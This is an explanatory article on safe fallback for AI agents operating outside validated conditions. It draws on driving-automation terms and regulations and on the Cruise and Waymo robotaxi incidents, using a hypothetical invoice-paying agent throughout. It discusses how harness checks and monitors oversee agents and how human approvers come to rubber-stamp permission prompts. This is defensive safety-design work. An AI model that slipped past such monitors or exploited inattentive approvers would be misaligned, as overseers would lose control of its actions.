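# Safe fallback for AI agents outside the conditions they were validated for

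## What is the problem, and which terms does it borrow from driving?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions over many steps, using software tools. Its validated assumptions are the conditions under which its developers tested it and found it acceptable, including conditions on the task, the tools, the data and the people who supervise it. Some of these assumptions will fail in use, and the agent or the system around it then needs a planned response, called a fallback. Road-vehicle engineers have had published terms for this problem since 2014, and people who work on agents have begun to borrow them.

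A hypothetical agent pays a company's supplier invoices. It may pay up to 5,000 euros per invoice, during working hours, to suppliers already on file. Normally it opens an invoice, looks up the supplier's account number, sends a payment order through the bank's programming interface and marks the invoice as paid in the ledger. In every test, the bank replied "accepted" or "rejected". One Friday afternoon, while the agent is halfway through a batch of forty invoices, the bank changes its interface, and some replies now read "pending", which nobody tested.

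The agent could carry on. If the model treats "pending" as a failure, it will send the order again, and the supplier will receive the money two or more times. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that get stuck repeating actions in long tasks with tools and lose track of the real state of whatever they are acting on. A damaged supplier file would be worse. Suppose a colleague re-imports the file and every account number slips down one row. Each payment then goes to the wrong company, but no limit stops it because it is still under 5,000 euros, in working hours and to a supplier on file.

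Stopping partway through a task can cause harm, although stopping looks safer and is close to the standard advice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that in high-stakes domains an agent should ask for clarification or abstain rather than make a confident error. Suppose the program ends after it sends the bank the nineteenth payment order but before it records the payment in the ledger. The ledger now lists a paid invoice as unpaid, and Monday's run pays it again. Twenty-one suppliers get nothing, and if no message went out, the company finds out when they call.

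Asking a person only helps if the person is there and checks the request. On a Friday afternoon the accounts clerk may have left, or may click "approve" as they did the last two hundred times. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Still, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how, after a lot of clicking, people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

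### How an agent acts, and where a monitor sits

A language model on its own produces text. The rest of the agent is ordinary software that runs the model in a loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this software the harness and scaffold. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes one turn of the loop. The model either writes a reply or requests a tool, which may be a programming interface, a command line or another agent. The software runs the tool and adds the output to the model's context, the text on which its next choice depends. The model chooses which tool to call, when to call it and with what arguments, so nobody scripts the order of the calls.

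For the invoice agent, a tool request is a line of structured text with a supplier, an account number and an amount. Money moves only when the harness passes that line to the bank, so a few lines of conventional code can first check whether the amount exceeds 5,000 euros and refuse the request if it does.

That check enforces a limit, whereas a monitor has the broader role of watching the agent or its surroundings and signaling that an assumption has failed or may have failed. A monitor can sit in the same gap or elsewhere, for instance as a separate program that tracks the version of the bank's interface or compares the bank statement with the ledger every hour.

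Developers will usually need more than one of these because the checks become possible at different times, as Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. A developer's software can check a plan against the user's instructions and the company's policy before the agent has observed the world. It needs an estimate of the world's current state to check whether the world still matches the certified conditions, and it can check whether execution stays safe only while the plan is running. In their example, a care robot is told to visit three rooms. The plan passes the first check, but a clinical procedure has closed Room 15, so the check on the world's state blocks that visit and allows the other two.

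The invoice agent's problems fall into similar groups. Software can check an amount against the limit before any payment. The slipped account numbers can be detected only by checking the current supplier file, and the "pending" reply arrives after the order has gone out.

Bensalem and colleagues phrase the check on the world's state as the question "is this a world in which we are certified to act". If the answer is no, their design restricts the plan, calls in a person or moves to a "minimal risk condition", a term they take from driving. Their position paper also makes a stronger claim, that any design with fewer than three separately certified layers must fail. That claim depends on how they define the three kinds of safety, but the point about timing holds without that claim.

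### Five terms from driving

Most of the driving vocabulary comes from *J3016* (2021), a set of definitions that the engineering body SAE International prepared jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It imposes no requirements. Its subject is the "dynamic driving task", which means the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, watching the road and reacting to it, but not choosing the destination.

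The **operational design domain (ODD)** is the set of conditions under which a driving system is designed to work. These include road type, weather, time of day, speed and traffic. Each feature has a single ODD, which can combine many variables, and the feature works as designed only while all of them are within bounds.

**Fallback** is the response when the system fails in a way that affects the driving, or when it leaves its ODD. A person who performs the fallback may continue driving or stop the vehicle, but an automated system that performs it must reach a minimal risk condition.

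A **minimal risk condition (MRC)** is a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A **minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM)** is the set of actions that gets the vehicle there. *J3016* has no entry for MRM. ISO's *Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) defines it as the automated system's own response to reach an MRC, while *Minimal risk manoeuvre* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, also covers a human driver who does the same. The wording is still changing, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/137 (UNR)* (2026), a proposed change to the draft United Nations regulation, would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

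A **fallback-ready user** is a person who is qualified and able to drive and is receptive to the system's request to take over. SAE International distinguishes receptivity from monitoring by comparing it to hearing a fire alarm, which doesn't require watching the alarm. A fallback-ready user may look away from the road but must respond when the system asks them to take over.

The five terms fit together in a motorway example. A car has a traffic-jam feature whose ODD is motorways in slow, dense traffic, in fair weather, with clearly visible lane lines. The system is driving, and the woman behind the wheel, the fallback-ready user, is answering e-mail. The lane lines fade for a short stretch, and the system steers by its digital map and the car ahead. A lapse this brief need not count as leaving the ODD. The car then reaches roadworks where the lane lines are missing for two kilometres. The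 system issues what SAE calls a request to intervene and the United Nations rules call a transition demand, and it keeps driving for at least several more seconds. If she takes the wheel and drives through the roadworks, she has performed the fallback, and the car does not need an MRC.

Suppose she does not react. This car can use a clear shoulder, and there is one alongside, so it switches on its hazard lights, slows, pulls over and stops. Those actions are the minimal risk manoeuvre. Once stopped on the shoulder, the car is in a minimal risk condition.

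### Who is the fallback: Level 3 and Level 4

SAE sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the car in the example is Level 3, even though it has just parked itself. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, explains in SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) that a Level 3 car may sometimes perform its own fallback but cannot guarantee it. If the same failure happened on a bridge with no shoulder, the car would need its driver. At Level 4, the system must always perform the fallback itself, so the person on board is a passenger and may be asleep. A Level 4 car may still alert the passenger as the motorway ends, but if nobody responds, it brings itself to an MRC.

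So the line between the levels marks a difference in promised roles, and is a poor guide to how capable the system is. The manufacturer assigns the level as a statement of design intent, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could establish it conclusively. A feature that reaches an MRC in most situations is Level 3, never "3.5". A person who has fallen asleep in a Level 3 car is still formally the fallback-ready user, but the car has no working fallback unless it has some other way of stopping itself. An agent whose settings name an accounts clerk as its human contact is in the same position while the clerk is on holiday.

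Level 3 also simplifies the problem less than it seems to. Wendling points out that a system cannot sensibly hand over in the middle of an emergency, so a Level 3 car has to deal with anything urgent before handing over. Level 4 has a weakness too, because its promise depends on what "minimal risk condition" means. According to an argument published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), if any stop qualifies, the distinction between the two levels disappears.

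The levels apply only to road vehicles, but the same choice arises with agents. On a Level 3 plan, the invoice agent's software holds back all further orders when the first "pending" arrives, sends the clerk the state of the batch and waits. On a Level 4 plan, the software also checks with the bank what happened to each uncertain order, corrects the ledger, locks the batch and leaves a notice. This plan works even at two in the morning because it doesn't depend on the clerk responding. A clerk who has to approve every payment is closer to a Level 2 driver, who must supervise the system the whole time.

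| Driving term | Nearest counterpart for an agent | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Validated assumptions, written down as limits | Up to 5,000 euros, working hours, suppliers on file, the bank interface as tested |
| "Limp-home mode", with reduced speed or range of movement | Degraded mode: a planned way of working with fewer permissions, tools or steps | Prepares payment orders but sends none |
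| Transition demand | Request for a handoff: the transfer of a task to a person, with the information needed to continue it | A message to the clerk listing paid, unpaid and uncertain invoices |
| Minimal risk condition | Safe halt: no harmful half-finished change remains, and someone knows that the agent stopped | Ledger matches bank, batch locked, notice sent |
| Fallback-ready user | A named person with the access and knowledge to take over | A clerk who can log in to the bank and finish the batch |

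What the maker of an automated vehicle must demonstrate applies fairly directly to AI agents. Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, asks for evidence that the vehicle is safe within its defined conditions, that it detects when they no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state, either by handing over to a driver or by reaching a minimal risk condition (MRC). These abilities depend on each other. An invoice agent with a flawless halting procedure will never use it if nothing in the system recognises "pending" as a warning. Even for cars, the list of triggers is unsettled. ISO left the decision to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) out of its standard because it has many possible causes and the industry has no general agreement on how to classify them.

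### Where the analogy is weak

A car's main task, driving, is the same on every trip, and a person or a dispatcher decides where to go. An agent often plans its own steps as well as carrying them out, which is like choosing the route. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* counts self-driving cars as agents too, because they run in a similar loop, but treats agents built on language models as a departure from such narrow systems. How much this difference matters depends on the agent. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* distinguishes domain-specific agents, which have a fixed range of tasks and only the tools for them, from general-purpose agents such as Claude Code, which can edit files, run commands and use the internet. The comparison with a car works best for domain-specific agents, such as the invoice agent. For general-purpose agents, it is an open question whether anyone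 can write the domain down; *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

A car can also pull onto the shoulder and stay there. An agent that stops may leave a payment in transit or a file half rewritten, and those go on having effects after it stops. But an agent sometimes has more time to decide what to do. A car at motorway speed cannot pause while its software works out a response, whereas most invoices can wait a few days with little harm.

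The car also has a licensed driver in the driver's seat with a steering wheel. SAE's definition requires a fallback-ready user to be qualified and able to take over. An agent may have no such person. The clerk may never have made a payment by hand in the bank's system, or may have forgotten how after the agent took over the work. If the agent runs overnight, nobody may be on duty.

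## What must an automated car do when it leaves the conditions it was designed for?

What the law requires depends mainly on whether someone in the car can take over. Regulators have written rules for both cars with a driver and driverless cars, some of which specify timing to the second, but they have written far less about how a stopped car gets moving again.

### With a driver: UN Regulation 157

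*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long stretches without input from the driver. The March 2023 version allows speeds of up to 130 km/h on roads, in practice motorways, that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. SAE's term for the driver is "fallback-ready user".

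The system must recognise every situation in which it has to return control to the driver, and the manufacturer must declare the types of situation when it applies for approval. Roadworks, bad weather and missing lane markings count as unplanned events, and the system must issue a transition demand, which asks the driver to take over, as soon as it detects one. It must do the same for any failure that prevents it from meeting the rules. A motorway exit is a planned event because the system knows about it in advance, and the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit even if the driver never responds.

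If a car holds a speed of 130 km/h while it waits ten seconds for the driver to take over, it travels 361 metres, and braking to a stop at 4 m/s² takes another 163 metres. The car therefore has to issue the takeover demand at least 524 metres before it leaves the conditions it was designed for. At 60 km/h the distance is about 200 metres.

| Time after the demand | What the system must do |
|---|---|
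| 0 seconds | Show a visual signal and add a sound or a vibration; suspend films, e-mail and the like on the car's own displays |
| While it waits | Keep driving; it may slow down, but may not normally stop unless the situation requires it |
| By 4 seconds | Escalate the warning, with a physical signal such as a vibration |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin the minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not responded |
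| During the manoeuvre | Switch on the hazard lights and aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² |
| Standstill | Switch itself off, leave the hazard lights on and stay put until a person moves the car |

Manufacturers must give the driver at least ten seconds to take over, but after a severe failure, such as the loss of an essential control unit, the system may start the manoeuvre at once. If a collision is imminent at any stage, the system must brake as hard as necessary. Whether ten seconds is enough depends on how quickly people take over, which experiments have measured.

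Taking hold of the wheel counts as a response only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance because their eyes are on the road or the mirrors. Drivers can override the system by steering firmly enough, but someone who rests a hand on the wheel while reading a phone hasn't taken over.

The braking limit of 4 m/s² is about 40% of the acceleration of free fall. This is firm braking, but the regulation defines an emergency stop as braking above 5 m/s². At 4 m/s², a car travelling at 130 km/h takes nine seconds to stop, which gives the drivers behind it some time to react. The system may brake harder briefly to jolt the driver to attention, or after a severe failure.

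The system has to check in advance that the driver can take over, because a transition demand is useless if the driver is asleep. It looks for signs such as blinking, open eyes, deliberate head or body movements, and use of the driver's controls. At least two of these must each have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. Otherwise, the system gives a warning, and if the driver doesn't react suitably within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. It must also issue one if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt.

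Together, these allowances could let a car travelling at 130 km/h cover about 2.1 kilometres with a sleeping driver before stopping. Suppose the driver falls asleep just after passing both checks, and the manufacturer uses all the detection time the rule permits. The car may drive for 30 seconds before the warning, 15 more before the demand and 10 more before the manoeuvre, and then brake for nine. A good system will detect the problem sooner, and the rule lets it judge the driver unavailable at any time.

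The driver must also be available before the system can be switched on. A similar rule would be useful for agents. It would keep the invoice agent from starting Friday's batch until the clerk had given some recent sign of being there.

### Why faster cars must be able to change lane

The original version of Regulation 157 capped the speed at 60 km/h. The United Nations later raised the cap to 130 km/h, but a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

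The likely reason is the risk to traffic behind the stopped car. Kröger and Brettin (2026) point out in *Automated vehicles* that stopping on a motorway is riskier than stopping in town because the speed difference between the stopped car and the traffic is greater. A system limited to 60 km/h will do most of its motorway driving in congestion, where a car that stops in its lane inconveniences drivers who are already moving slowly. In free-flowing traffic, drivers may approach the stopped car at 130 km/h. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so they need almost five times as much road to brake as they would at 60 km/h.

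The car may change lane only if that reduces the risk, and normally not in the first three seconds of the manoeuvre. During the lane change it replaces the hazard lights with the indicator, so that other drivers can see where it is going. If it cannot reach the shoulder, it stops in its own lane.

### Without a driver: the EU's rules

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the approval rules for driverless vehicles in the European Union. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a fixed area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. It includes no transition demand (a request for a human to take over driving), since there may be nobody aboard who can drive.

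It is therefore more important that the system notices the edge of its operational design domain (ODD) in time. The manufacturer sets the boundaries, and the system must recognise conditions including rain, snow, fog, time of day, light, lane markings and road type. It must detect when a condition no longer holds and be able to anticipate leaving the domain. For example, a shuttle restricted to daylight can work out before it departs whether it will arrive before dusk.

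When the vehicle reaches a boundary of the conditions it was designed for, it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre and warn its operator, if it has one. It aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s², the same figure as in Regulation 157, and must stop "in the safest possible place", given the traffic and the road. Passengers must also be able to request the manoeuvre.

A remote operator may ask the vehicle to stop, or may confirm a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes while stationary, but may not drive it. The automated system does all the driving, whereas under Regulation 157 the driver takes over the whole task.

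The vehicle may leave its stopped state only after its self-checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause of the stop is gone, so this wording would let a vehicle clear itself to resume. Regulation 157 is stricter, because the car stays stopped until a person moves it, and the driver must restart the engine before using the system again. ISO 23793-1, the standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, is also stricter, because according to Kröger and Brettin it always requires a person to interact with the system before operation resumes.

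The same choice arises with the invoice agent if its software is allowed to unlock the batch once the bank's replies look normal again. An "accepted" reply to the next test order shows that the symptom has gone, but not what happened to the orders that came back as "pending", which are the ones that could be paid twice.

In March 2026 the European Commission amended these rules with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The amendment does not change the requirements on domain exit, braking or leaving the stopped state. It adds a separate annex for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h, and is a step towards letting manufacturers sell such cars without the earlier limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year.

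The new annex sensibly lets a parking car carry on at once if it only appeared to leave its domain, perhaps because its position reading was briefly wrong, and it confirms that it is still inside. If the system recognises misuse or damage, the car must go straight to a minimal risk condition. The distinction matters for any automated system with sensitive monitors, because operators will soon ignore one that halts at every false alarm.

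### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted broader rules for automated driving systems, including those in vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. The systems must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

Two parallel texts exist because countries belong to two different treaties. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. A global technical regulation does not bind manufacturers directly. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, each country is expected to begin adopting some or all of it into national law, and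 must give notice of why if it finds it cannot.

Regulation 185 is not in force yet either. UN News reported in June that it would take effect in about a month, but it was still a draft in the formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). Member countries have six months from that notice to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth do. On that timetable, it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

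The new texts work differently from Regulation 157. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that they rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, records the co-chair's remark. Some numbers from Regulation 157 remain. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026), an edit to the global text, puts the 4 m/s² figure into a table on fallback.

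The change from "minimal risk condition" to "mitigated risk condition" keeps the abbreviation MRC but weakens its meaning. "Mitigated" suggests only that the system has reduced the risk, while "minimal" suggests that no safer state was available.

The rules establish when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but the drafters deliberately left open how it gets there and where it ends up. Under proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should be fully stopped with the parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. The document's examples of where it might stop include the traffic lane, the shoulder, a motorway exit and the nearest parking space, depending on the situation and what the system can do.

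That range is so wide that a car that stops in the middle lane and a car that drives itself to a parking space could both satisfy the requirement. SAE pointed out a related gap in a comment on the draft, GlobalAutoRegs' *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026). The regulation doesn't define an unsafe place to stop, which also affects which failed fallbacks manufacturers have to report.

China is writing its own version, the national standard GB 44721:2026. China's representative told the UN working party in January that the standard builds on the draft global text and adds more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

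### Does any stop count?

The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith proposed a way to narrow that range in a 2022 argument published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. He splits the minimal risk condition (MRC) in two. The attainable MRC is the best state the vehicle can reach given the limits of its driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The expected MRC is the state it ought to reach given the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings, with no allowance for defects in the driving system.

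Smith uses three examples, all with a Level 4 system. In one, a car's driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic. The car may be unable to reach the shoulder, so it stops in its lane, turns on its flashers and calls for help. A perfect driving system could have done no better, and the attainable and expected conditions are the same. They are also the same in another example, where a blizzard suddenly makes a narrow road impassable for every vehicle on it.

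In another case, a car hits a deer and loses critical sensors. It can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, so stopping in the lane may again be the best it can do. But the shoulder is free and the wheels, engine and brakes still work, so the expected condition was a stop on the shoulder, and the driving system has failed to reach it. Smith adds that such a failure need not mean the system was badly designed, since engineers plan for some failures and may reasonably accept a few. The definition should still count it as a failure.

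Without the distinction, an MRC would be whatever state a system can reach in its current circumstances. Any system that manages to stop at all would then, by definition, always reach an MRC, which is all that Level 4 requires. A system that can only stop in its own lane would therefore qualify as Level 4, although engineers have long used such a system as the standard example of Level 3.

Smith admits that his fix has a drawback. Someone has to decide where the driving system ends and the rest of the car begins, and a brake actuator could belong to either. This is harder in vehicles designed for automation from the start, and I would not expect two manufacturers to draw the line in the same place. Even so, a fuzzy boundary seems better than a standard that every stopped car meets, and J3016 already relies on a similar boundary elsewhere.

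Some of the rules above are closer to the attainable MRC, others to the expected MRC. Regulation 157 calls for the stopping place with the least risk "achievable under the given circumstances" and lists system failures among those circumstances, which is close to the attainable MRC. Its 60 km/h rule is closer to the expected MRC, because a manufacturer that wants higher speeds cannot use its system's inability to change lanes as an excuse. The EU's "safest possible place" takes account of traffic and infrastructure but does not mention the limits of the driving system, so it also seems closer to the expected MRC. The proposed UN guidance lets the end state vary with system capabilities, so it is closer to the attainable MRC.

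The distinction is easy to apply to the invoice agent. If the bank's whole interface goes down, no software could find out whether the nineteenth payment went through, so a locked batch with a note about the uncertain order is the best anyone could expect. If the bank is working but the developers never gave the agent permission to look up a payment's status, the agent may leave the same locked batch and note. That halt falls short of what the company should expect, and the remedy is to change the agent's permissions.

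### A stopped car is not yet safe

A car may still be in danger after it reaches its expected MRC. Kröger and Brettin stress that an MRC is only the least risky state available at the time. A car stopped in a motorway lane is an obvious hazard, and one stopped on the hard shoulder can become less safe as the traffic changes.

Getting to a safer place has its own risks. Crossing three busy lanes to reach a shoulder may be more dangerous than stopping where the car is. In a guide from BSI, the best option is therefore the combination of manoeuvre and final position with the lowest overall risk.

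After the stop, a remote operator can leave the car where it is, send it back into traffic or let it limp to a better spot. Kröger and Brettin describe how each choice can go wrong on a motorway. If the car limps towards the shoulder, the operator's connection may drop halfway, or the fault may make the car swerve into a faster lane. Drivers who have got used to the stationary car may not expect it to move. Even if the car has no fault and stopped only for rain that has since ended, joining fast traffic from a standstill may be riskier than waiting.

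The right choice depends heavily on why the car stopped. A car that stopped for fog can drive on when the fog lifts, but one with a failed power supply probably needs a tow truck. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 possible causes. Some arise within the ODD, such as a broken sensor, a software error, a lost radio link or sudden black ice. Others arise at the limits of the ODD, for instance when the car leaves it and the driver doesn't take over. A third group covers causes that the designers never considered, including strange combinations of events and careless behaviour by passengers.

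They took five of the causes and used a branching series of yes-or-no questions to trace what could happen next. In most of the cases, the car could start its manoeuvre safely and reach a minimal risk condition (MRC). In some, it would have kept driving while breaking traffic rules or exceeding its design limits. In many branches, the car eventually returned to traffic for a while, sometimes with a partly defective driving system, because staying where it was would have been worse.

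At most eight knowledgeable people built the trees in two brainstorming sessions, and they attached no probabilities to the branches. The trees therefore can't be used to estimate how often any of these outcomes would occur, but they do show that "stop, then wait for help" leaves many decisions to the operator, who has to make them quickly and often with the damaged car as the main source of information.

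The law gives that operator little guidance. Kröger and Brettin find that EU, German, Swiss and American rules and the main technical standards lack detailed requirements for leaving an MRC. The EU requires the cause to be gone first, but they find nothing on what to do when it can't go away, or when the car has lost only part of its capability, such as its backup power. The EU leaves the procedure to the manufacturer's operating manual. German and Swiss rules go somewhat further and have the operator check and approve the manoeuvres the car proposes.

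Their verdict on the EU rules is slightly too harsh. The European Commission allows an operator to request that a stopped vehicle crawl to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h, using whatever capability it has left. But that permission appears in the definition of an operator, and it is hard to reconcile with the rule that the vehicle may not leave the minimal risk condition (MRC) until the cause has gone. The rules also provide no test for when crawling is safer than staying.

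Kröger and Brettin suggest dealing with part of the problem before the trip begins. If stopping on a stretch of road would leave the car in an unacceptable position, manufacturers should perhaps exclude that stretch from the ODD, even if the car can drive it. This seems to me the most useful idea in the paper for people who build agents. The invoice agent may be excellent at paying through a certain bank, but if that bank offers no way to check or cancel an order, the agent can't safely stop once it has sent one. Its developers could exclude that bank from its validated conditions for that reason alone.

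### How often, how risky and for how long

If no stop is perfectly safe, a manufacturer needs a way to decide which stops are acceptable. Kröger and Brettin trace one answer to *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues, 2021), which argues for a hierarchy of MRCs to suit different kinds of breakdown. According to Kröger and Brettin, whether an MRC is acceptable depends on how often vehicles resort to it, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves it.

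A simple way to combine the three is to multiply them:

expected collisions per million km = stops per million km × chance of a collision per minute stopped × average minutes until the car is moved

The figures below are invented.

| Where the car stops | Stops per million km | Chance of a collision per minute | Minutes until moved | Expected collisions per million km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.020 |
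| Hard shoulder | 20 | 1 in 50,000 | 60 | 0.024 |
| Hard shoulder, faster recovery | 20 | 1 in 50,000 | 15 | 0.006 |

In this example, a minute stopped in the lane is fifty times as dangerous as a minute stopped on the shoulder. Shoulder stops still cause slightly more collisions overall, because they happen ten times as often and last six times as long. Sending a recovery crew sooner cuts collisions from shoulder stops by three quarters without any change to the car.

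The multiplication is crude because it gives every minute the same risk, although the first minute in a fast lane is probably the worst, before other drivers have noticed the obstacle. It also leaves out the risk of the manoeuvre itself and of rejoining traffic afterwards. It gives all collisions the same weight, although one at 130 km/h is far more likely to kill someone than one at low speed. A manufacturer could add terms for each of these factors, but would need data that a new system doesn't have.

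For the invoice agent, the harm is mostly money, and the amount can depend mainly on how quickly someone responds. Suppose the agent halts twice a month and a locked batch costs the company 10 euros an hour in late fees and staff time. If the clerk resolves each halt within two hours, the monthly cost is at most 40 euros. If both halts happen at five on a Friday afternoon and wait until nine on Monday, the cost is 1,280 euros, even though the agent stops in the same state.

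## How have these fallbacks worked on real roads?

Most of the public evidence comes from Cruise and Waymo, two robotaxi companies in San Francisco. Cruise has since closed, while Waymo is expanding to more cities. With no driver on board, their cars have to perform the fallback themselves, sometimes with advice from remote staff who can see through the cameras.

### A car that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath

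On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, hit her, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over, and dragged her about six metres.

Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate its dealings with regulators, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical cause. It published both reports (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines and adds the safety analysis that both firms had excluded from their scope.

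| Seconds after the impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 30 km/h, and its software registers a collision on the side |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off to pull over, and reaches 12 km/h |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins, because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect by video and sound while the car is still moving |
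| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels puts the car into a degraded state, which makes it stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The software made two factual errors, one of them about where the woman was. It located impacts using the objects it had been tracking just beforehand, but she was lying so close to the bumper that the laser sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the response to a side impact was to drive to the outermost lane and stop there. Exponent considers the error about her position the root cause.

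The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have stayed where it was even after that mistake. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software classified the car as not yet in an acceptable place to stop.

The software also stopped classifying her as a person, but this didn't change what the car did after the crash, because its designers had programmed it to treat anything it hit as a possible pedestrian unless the object was a vehicle or something else large. They had made much less allowance for uncertainty about where the object was than about what it was.

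Exponent found no broken part and no software fault, so the car would have passed a self-test. A much cruder check ended the dragging by detecting that one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, without any information about the cause. Without this check, according to the investigation, the car might have gone on for up to 30 metres.

Koopman concludes that a "minimal risk condition" is relative at best, and that a car should not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone under the car. He thinks this car should have waited briefly for remote staff, who connected within five seconds. One of them reported seeing the woman on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Koopman also suggests that the designers may have wanted cars to clear the lane quickly because Cruise had drawn heavy criticism for cars that stopped and blocked traffic.

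The federal regulator's closing file, NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), records that Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles because they might pull over after a collision when they should stay still. The company told the agency that with the new version the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. Waymo has had a similar but milder problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* covers Waymo software released between August and November 2025 that could make a vehicle drive past a stopped school bus when staying put would have been safer, although no collision resulted.

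A rule that a stopped car should never move without permission would also cause harm. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, retells Sherman Watson's account of sitting in a stationary Waymo one night in May 2026 while two vandals smashed the windshield. For about ten minutes he could not get customer service to move the car. The better, narrower lesson from the Cruise crash is that pulling over is itself a driving task, and the Cruise car began it just after an event that had made its information unreliable.

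The same thing can happen with software that cleans up after itself. Suppose the invoice agent's halting routine reopens every invoice that lacks a confirmed payment. If the nineteenth order did go through, reopening its invoice causes the double payment that the halt was meant to prevent. The routine should first check with the bank whether the order went through, and leave the invoice locked if it gets no clear answer.

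### A thousand cars with the same problem

On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

When a car's software is uncertain, it may also request confirmation of its choice from remote staff before proceeding. The blackout caused a spike in these requests that led to a backlog, and some cars stood in traffic waiting for an answer. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and tow-truck operators spent hours removing some of them. Mayor Daniel Lurie heard that Waymos were blocking emergency vehicles and phoned the company's chief executive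 to get them off the road. Waymo suspended the service that evening, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

Each of those requests was reasonable, but so many at once caused trouble. Such a surge is hard to foresee, even from years of records of ordinary days. In an invented example, each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of needing help in any ten-minute period, so about ten need help at a time. If the cars' problems are unrelated, more than 25 will need help in the same period less than once a year. But if a blackout raises every car's chance to 20%, about 200 will need help in the same ten minutes. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

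Bryant Walker Smith, who proposed the distinction between attainable and expected stopping states, saw another problem in the pictures from that night. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so a car at the back of the queue might receive a good answer and still be unable to move. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests that clearing such a jam may require releasing certain cars before others, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

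Smith also offers some explanations that he labels as speculation. The phone networks may have failed, so that requests never arrived. The cars may have rejected the advice they received. Or the company may have sorted and assigned requests poorly once there were more than its staff could handle, which can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. In its account, Waymo confirms a backlog but does not mention lost connections, which several experts suspected at the time. The remedy depends on the cause, because extra staff would not help a car that cannot reach them.

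Waymo announced a fix that would reduce the number of requests. An update gives the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". Waymo reasoned that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and that they no longer suited the fleet's size. The company also promised to revise its emergency plans and keep extending its training for first responders.

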